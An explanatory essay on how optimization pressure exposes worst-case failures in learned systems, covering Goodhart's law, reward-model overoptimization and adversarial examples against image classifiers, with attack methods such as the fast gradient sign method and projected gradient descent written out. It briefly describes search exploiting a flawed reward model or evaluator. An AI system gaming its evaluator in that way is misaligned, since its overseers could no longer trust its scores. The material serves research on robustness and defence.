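# Optimization pressure and generalization: why hard search exposes failures in learned systems that ordinary inputs do not

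## Average-case and worst-case behaviour of a learned system

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its builders choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run an algorithm that changes the parameters little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples. Image classifiers, chatbots and game-playing programs are all built with some version of this procedure. Such a system can be right on almost every input it ordinarily meets and still fail on an input that a search has picked out because it scores highly. This is possible because average behaviour over many inputs is a different quantity from behaviour at a few extreme ones.

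### What a test score measures

The examples come from somewhere: photographs on the web, say, or questions from users. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs that this source yields, with their frequencies. Before training, engineers set some examples aside. Afterwards they run the system on them, give each output a loss (a number that is higher the worse the output is) and take the mean:

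$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)]$$

Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs and $\ell(x)$ the loss on input $x$. A system *generalizes* if its average loss stays low on new inputs from $D$. Its largest loss, $\max_x \ell(x)$, can still be high, because an input that turns up once in a million draws adds only a millionth of its loss to the average. A test of a few thousand examples will almost certainly not contain that input.

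The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a toy experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows the gap between average-case and worst-case behaviour. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. But it had learned an ellipsoid boundary with most of its axes wrong, which cut through one sphere or the other and left some legitimate points on the wrong side. Zero errors in 10 million samples implies an error rate below roughly three in ten million, which is excellent average-case performance but still leaves room for errors.

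How much this matters depends on how much harm a single error can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the aim is to avoid worst-case failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that worst-case robustness could continue to lag behind average performance, given the weaknesses of otherwise very strong systems. It reports that safety researchers often assumed the worst case would improve by itself as the average did.

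### Answering, sampling and searching

People put learned systems to at least three uses, and a rare flaw has different consequences in each.

The simplest use of a learned system is to answer ordinary inputs. A photo app, for example, labels the pictures its users take. Its test score predicts its error rate on those pictures fairly well, as long as they resemble the test examples. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* says that training a model to behave acceptably on average likewise gives a safety guarantee only while the inputs in use follow the training distribution.

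A system can also imitate a distribution by sampling from it. A language model that continues a text draws each continuation roughly as often as it would occur in the texts it learned from. If one continuation in 10,000 is terrible in those texts, about one in 10,000 of the model's outputs will be too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe.

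In the remaining use, the system's output is a score, and a process searches for the candidate that scores highest. A trained model in this role is a *learned evaluator*. An example is a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. The frequency of a flaw in the training distribution matters much less here than whether the flawed candidate scores high and whether the search is wide enough to reach it.

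The score that the search maximises is the *proxy*, and what people wanted the score to measure is the *true objective*. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the process selects for a high score. The simplest case is best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score; pressure there grows with N. (For a policy, a system that maps situations to actions or prompts to answers, researchers often use the KL divergence instead, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from their starting distribution.)

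Even moderate optimization pressure can make unlikely outcomes likely. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant (2018) points out that a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) almost never exceeds 4, while the largest of sufficiently many draws almost always does. He also shows that a tiny change in the selection criterion can reverse the result. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it may lie near either end. With a huge number of draws, it is almost certainly near 1, but changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes it almost certainly near 0.

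### A worked example

Suppose a grader scores a large stock of options (plans, answers, designs). For 9,999 in every 10,000, true worth follows a standard normal distribution and the grade equals the true worth. The remaining one in 10,000 has a true worth of −10 and a grade of +10. A searcher draws N options at random and keeps the one with the highest grade.

- The chance that none of the N options is flawed is $0.9999^N$.
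- In that case the searcher gets the largest of N normal draws. Call its average $m(N)$. There is no exact formula for it, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100, and an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24, 3.86 and 4.39 for the next three powers of ten.
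- If there is at least one flawed option, it wins, because a normal draw above 10 essentially never happens. The searcher then gets −10.

The expected true worth of the winner is therefore

$$0.9999^N\, m(N)\;-\;10\,(1-0.9999^N).$$

For N = 1,000 the first factor is 0.905, so the sum is 0.905 × 3.24 − 10 × 0.095, or about 2.0. The other rows follow in the same way.

| N | Chance of a flawed option | m(N) | Expected grade of winner | Expected true worth |
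|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.51 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.24 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.86 | 7.7 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 4.39 | 10.0 | −10.0 |

As N increases, expected worth rises to a peak of about 2.5 when N is around 250, then falls toward −10, while the grade rises throughout.

An ordinary test gives little warning. A tester who checks 1,000 random options has a probability of $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, of finding no flawed ones and concluding that the grader is perfect. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the tester would need to check about 30,000 options. Even a tester who knew the exact averages would find them reassuring, because over the whole distribution the grader overestimates worth by an average of 0.002, and grade and worth have a correlation of 0.98.

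The direction of the error also matters. Had the grader given some excellent options a −10, the search would have passed them over and still found an option almost as good. Search favours options that the grader overestimates over those it underestimates, whereas a test average weighs both errors equally. In this example, anyone who looked at the grades could see that something was wrong, because the best sound options score around 4 or 5 and the flawed ones score 10. There is no reason to expect such a clear gap in a real score.

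One response is to search less hard. *Embedded Agency* describes *quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2015, which picks at random from the top fraction $f$, by score, of a distribution that one trusts on average. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most $c$, the expected overestimate of the pick is at most $c/f$. In the example $c$ is 0.002, so setting $f$ to 1% gives a bound of 0.2. One in a hundred options in that top group is flawed, and the pick has an expected worth of about 2.5, as good as the best that best-of-N can reach. But the method depends on a good guess for $f$. At one in 10,000 the top group contains only flawed options, and the average score rises with each reduction in $f$ up to that point. *Embedded Agency* raises the difficulty of choosing $f$ as a general problem with the method, along with the question of where a trusted distribution would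 come from.

### Two ways selection goes wrong

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. Causal and adversarial Goodhart need someone to intervene in the system or to game the measure. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, in which someone sets a threshold and keeps whatever scores above it.

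In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so the option with the highest proxy score probably owes part of its score to noise. For example, height correlates with basketball ability, but the best player is under seven feet tall, and a random seven-footer is probably worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, an analyst estimates the value of three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks it overestimates its value by that much on average.

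The loss has a simple size when worth $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected worth of an option with proxy score $\hat{x}$; with both means at zero it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat{x}]=\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The searcher overestimates the value of high-scoring options, but it never does worse by searching harder, and taking the top-scoring option is still the right choice.

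That comfort depends on how the errors are distributed. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates are off by about $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates are off by about $100. Choosing the highest estimate picks one of the bad five roughly nine times in ten, because the larger errors produce the highest estimates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that as selection tightens, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly if the error is normally distributed, but can turn negative if the error follows a power law, where huge values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to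 the goal's. The outcome also depends on how error and goal are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where this relationship causes maximising the proxy to minimise the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and worth changes at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 2.72 metres, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that he would have struggled to play basketball because he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to data that curve slightly in the observed range and sharply outside it, or a different process may govern the extreme region. For the second case, they set the goal to $M + x$ up to some score $a$ and to $M + y$ above it, where $M$ is the metric. The worked example uses this formula with $x = 0$ and $y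 = -20$. It contains no regressional Goodhart, because the grader makes no error on sound options.

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, describes a world with limited resources to devote to two goods, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. Maximising happiness alone drives beauty to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with three units of each good, a total of six, but a slight gain if it started with two of each, a total of four. Whether maximising a bad proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected good can fall.

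Under regressional Goodhart with normal or bounded noise, true value lags behind the score but keeps rising as optimization pressure increases. A curve that rises and then falls therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues saw such curves with reward models and expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible, though their formula doesn't rule out other kinds of noise as the cause. *Embedded Agency* rates the extremal form as harder to anticipate because mild pressure may give no sign of the later fall.

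### Who does the searching

Best-of-N suggests somebody comparing candidates one by one. Most searches are less explicit, and many have no hostile party behind them.

Training is a search over parameter settings. When developers train a language model against a reward model, each update shifts the model towards answers that score higher. *Goodhart's Curse* observes that following a gradient uphill amplifies errors that make scores too high, just as choosing among options does. Ordinary training has the same structure. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Held-out test examples help because they are, in the terms of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a second proxy with independent errors.

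The system itself may also search. A program that plans can compare possible actions and take the one its learned evaluator rates highest. Searching a large space for high values can lead it to an action the evaluator overestimates, even without malicious intent, and a more capable planner searches a larger space. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raises the separate concern that the objective such a system plans towards may differ from the one its training rewarded.

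An outside attacker, by contrast, wants an error and needs only one. An attacker with access to the network can also search for one much more effectively than by drawing inputs at random. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter, and the same calculus gives how the loss changes with each pixel of an input image. The attacker can therefore compute, for all the pixels at once, which way to nudge each one to make the answer worse.

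## Small changes that flip an image classifier's answer

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a score for every class in its training data, such as "dog" or "ship". Most people would expect two pictures that look identical to get the same answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that expectation with a search. For a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choice, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

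$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ is the network's answer, $n$ is the number of values in the picture, and the last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they ran a standard optimization algorithm on a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and varied the weight to find a small change that flipped the answer.

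The search succeeded for every image the researchers tried in every network. The networks included several classifiers of handwritten digits, the photo classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The researchers altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet labeled them all "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per value, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They called such images *adversarial examples*.

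Random noise did much less damage. On the handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the pictures hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The changes found by search had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to zero.

At least part of the weakness comes from something the networks share, rather than from accidental flaws unique to each. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of the digit collection and tested one network on adversarial examples computed for another. At their original size, the changes carried over weakly, causing an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

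The paper ends with a conjecture that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers among the reals: they are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet virtually every test image has one close to it.

### Why a searched change does what noise does not

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w\cdot x$, and an attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\eta$ is the list of changes, the new score is

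$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\eta_i.$$

The attacker can maximize each term of the sum separately by setting $\eta_i$ to $+\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The best change is therefore $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises the score by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, or $\varepsilon m n$ if the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$. For a fixed limit on each pixel, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

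A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any given image its loss $J$ behaves roughly like one:

$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\eta\cdot\nabla_x J.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, so it plays the part that $w$ played before. The attack that follows is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only one step.

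Some numbers show how much the choice of signs matters. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of them a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, a single brightness step. With signs that follow the gradient, every value pushes the score the same way:

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9.$$

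With random signs the pushes mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size (one standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.015.$$

The aimed change moves the score $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, times as far as a typical random change. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "ship" against "dog", the aimed change can take a picture from 95% dog to about 5% dog, while the random one leaves it within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%.

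Drawing more random changes hardly helps. The largest of 100,000 normal draws averages 4.39 standard deviations, so a tester who tried 100,000 random sign patterns and kept the worst would move the score by about 0.067, or 1/88 as far as one gradient step moves it. The tester could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the classifier is stable. In a picture with only four values, the aimed change would move the score just twice as far as a typical random one, which is why intuitions formed in two or three dimensions are misleading here.

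Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after the attack. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Both attacks used $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks gave little protection, since an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate.

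As a control, they trained the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. Its error on attacked digits was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, compared with 17.9% after training on attacked digits.

They also moved an image step by step along the attack direction and found that errors filled long, unbroken stretches of the path. This contradicts the idea that errors lie in scattered pockets, and it helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If errors fill a broad region in some direction, two networks with roughly similar gradients will both err there. When their deep network and a linear one both misclassified an attacked digit, the two networks gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

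However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how a network's output bends between an image and its attacked version and found more bending in that direction than in random directions, contrary to what the linear account assumes. Adding up many small pushes still explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain why training would produce gradients that line up with patterns people can't see.

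### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training produces such gradients because the invisible patterns are informative. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

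$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is *robust* if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ in some permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict an image's label, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

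To show that such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they chose a new target class and searched for a tiny change that made an ordinary network answer with that class. They then labeled the changed image with the target class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

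| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the changes must contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict their classes.

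Changing a dog photograph so that it scores as "cat" may add faint visible traces of a cat, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such traces can account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random-target result. The fixed-relabelling result is harder to explain this way. If every dog is relabelled "cat", the visible dog shape predicts "cat" throughout the new training set, and a network that relied on it would label normal dogs as cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly.

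In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly resistant to attack, although its training had involved no attacks. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data.

If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, so an attack on one will work on another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs. The better a design learned from the relabelled images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also misled ordinary networks of that design.

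They acknowledge that their account does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that use no predictive pattern, and a new network can learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of parameters.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they are less strange than the relabelling experiment makes them seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment tests only classification,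 so it doesn't show whether a network can do this.

### Errors close to nearly every point

A different explanation does not depend on special patterns in the data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew it from their experiment with concentric spheres, where they also measured how far a typical point is from the nearest error.

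They trained a standard network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point, following the gradient of the loss, and pulling the point back onto its sphere after each step. Every error they found was therefore a legitimate input with a known correct answer. On the inner sphere, of radius 1, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

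Geometry forces errors to be this close. Suppose the misclassified points make up 1% of the inner sphere. To keep them as far as possible from everything else, the best arrangement is a single round cap at one pole. But on a sphere with $n$ dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point follows approximately a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever pole we choose. A cap with 1% of the surface must then begin only $2.33/\sqrt n$ above the equator, since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. More generally, if the network gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

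$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $n=500$ and 1% errors this gives 0.10. Doubling the distance would mean cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. At one in ten million the limit is still only 0.23, not far above the measured 0.18. The limit applies to every classifier, whatever its design, and the three designs that Gilmer and colleagues trained all came close to it.

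The researchers also found that normal training can introduce errors into a network that has none. For one of their networks, they could tell from the parameters whether it would ever make an error. They started this network at a setting with no errors and trained it further in the normal way. The average loss fell, but the worst loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

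The sphere result may not carry over well to photographs, and some of the evidence against it comes from Gilmer and colleagues. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors for handwritten digits that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of digits would therefore allow errors about five times farther away than the network's, so something else must bring them close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

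Vulnerability isn't inevitable, even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that yields a nearly perfect, attack-resistant classifier from a modest amount of data, and one of Gilmer's networks reached a perfect solution when given unlimited training points. The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and it means that those errors lie close to typical points on the spheres.

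The two explanations are compatible because they address different questions. The geometry explains how a classifier can make no errors on a test set even though a search easily finds errors near the test images. Non-robust features explain why separate networks err on the same images, which the geometry does not, and they fit real photographs better. However, they explain less about how far a typical image must be from an error.

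### Training against the search

If ordinary training ignores the worst inputs near each example, one remedy is to put them into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

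The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that largest loss small on average. This procedure is called *adversarial training*. The average is still over the training distribution $D$, so it covers inputs near ordinary images but not inputs far from all of them.

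Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent*. This search starts at a random point within the permitted range, then repeatedly takes a small gradient-sign step to raise the loss and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. Whether the defence holds depends on how close the search gets to the true maximum. To test this, they restarted the search 100,000 times from different points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient searches won't find a much higher loss, although a rare, isolated maximum could still exist.

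Adversarial training helped a great deal, but a harder search still found more errors in the trained networks:

| Search against the trained network | Accuracy on MNIST digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | | 45.8% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% | |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | |
| 100 steps, 20 starting points | 89.3% | |

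The permitted change was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the digits and 8 out of 255 for the photographs. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated its robustness by ten percentage points.

Training a network to resist these attacks takes more computation, because every training image has to be attacked. With the usual ten steps per attack, one round of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It also takes a larger network, because the boundary between two classes has to bend around a small box at each image instead of just passing between points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against the strong attack learned nothing and gave the same answer to every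 image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. The amount of data increases even more than the computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic ones for their best network.

Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% after adversarial training scored 95.2% after normal training. Non-robust features would explain the drop, since adversarial training stops a network from using some patterns that predict the label. But the drop isn't universal. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds that classifier. On digits, Goodfellow and colleagues saw the ordinary error rate fall from 0.94% to 0.84% with adversarial training. On photographs the drop has persisted, and *Improving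 Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it a common trade-off.

The protection also depends on which attacks the developers anticipated. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against large one-step attacks learned the peculiarities of that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step version. The digit network trained for changes of up to 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Other kinds of defence have failed similarly. *Defensive distillation*, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another, withstood the attacks known when it appeared, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger ones and concluded that the defence had limited value. A defence may survive existing attacks only because those searches are weak, so its measured accuracy under attack is an upper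 limit that a better search can lower.

### How robust the best classifiers are

To make results comparable, researchers now test models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and record the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much accuracy on unaltered images robust models lose, counts 98 entries for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with changes of up to 4/255.

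The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 93.68% of photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The best networks without any defence are close to 100% on ordinary photographs. After more than a decade of research, the leading network still misclassifies about one photograph in four when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, even though the task has only ten classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports gains on much smaller networks, raising the accuracy of one under a combination of attacks by about 5%, with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

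Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic images of perfect quality it becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ here is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. Extrapolated, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$.

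This extrapolation is uncertain because it spans nine orders of magnitude and assumes today's networks and training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the computation required. Their formula has some support within the range they tested, since it predicted which combinations of network size and data would be efficient, and networks built to those predictions beat the previous record.

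The team examined the images because the predicted ceiling was below 100%. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test photographs. Three team members labeled these and gave the original label about 64% of the time. If people would label all the other photographs correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This was a small check by people who knew the project. It also doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them, because this attack targeted the network.

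They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the pictures no longer clearly showed what their labels said. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the search had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network. Such an image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person's judgement of it changes too. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the original label, even if the attack has changed what the picture shows, so its own proxy for error failed under the search.

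Invalid images account for only part of the gap between the network and people. Without them, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy rises to 96.46%. In the remaining 1,902 failures, people could still see the right answer.

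## Images built to maximise a classifier's score

An adversarial attack on a photograph has to stay close to that photograph. A search for a *maximal stimulus*, the input that drives one output of a network as high as possible, can instead start from random noise and change the image in any way that raises the score. With an ordinary classifier, the search for a maximal "cat" usually ends at something like television static, or at a pattern that no person would call a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability close to 100%.

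### Gradient ascent on a class score

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion is known as the *softmax*:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

To build an image $x$ that scores highly for a chosen class $c$, a researcher can proceed as follows.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
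2. Compute the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$ with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ along the gradient, and reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit:
$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x_t),\,0,\,1\big).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes a threshold or the steps run out.

None of the steps refers to real photographs, so nothing keeps the search near them.

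A search can increase the probability of "cat" by raising the "cat" logit or by lowering the others. With ten classes and equal logits, each class has a probability of 10%. To reach 90%, the "cat" logit must exceed the other nine by 4.4. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) observe in *Feature Visualization* that lowering the others is often easier. They got better-looking pictures by maximising the logit instead of the probability, though they add that the reason may simply be that the softmax is harder to optimise through.

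### Near-certain answers about unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches on LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most of their searches used evolution, which needs only the network's outputs, instead of gradients. The program stored the best image so far for each class, altered one of them at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the altered one scored higher.

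Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel value mutated separately. In the indirect version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures from such formulas by selecting the ones they liked, so the method could produce recognisable objects, and the researchers hoped it would.

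| Network | Representation | Generations | Median confidence in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%. The direct search worked much less well on AlexNet, but it still produced static that scored at least 99% for 45 classes. Gradient ascent from a nearly blank image reached 99.99%, and most of the resulting images were again unrecognisable.

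The patterned images often made some sense to people who knew the target class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the classifier's confidence usually fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. To score highly, an image needs only features that separate its class from the other 999, and arranging them into an object does not raise the score.

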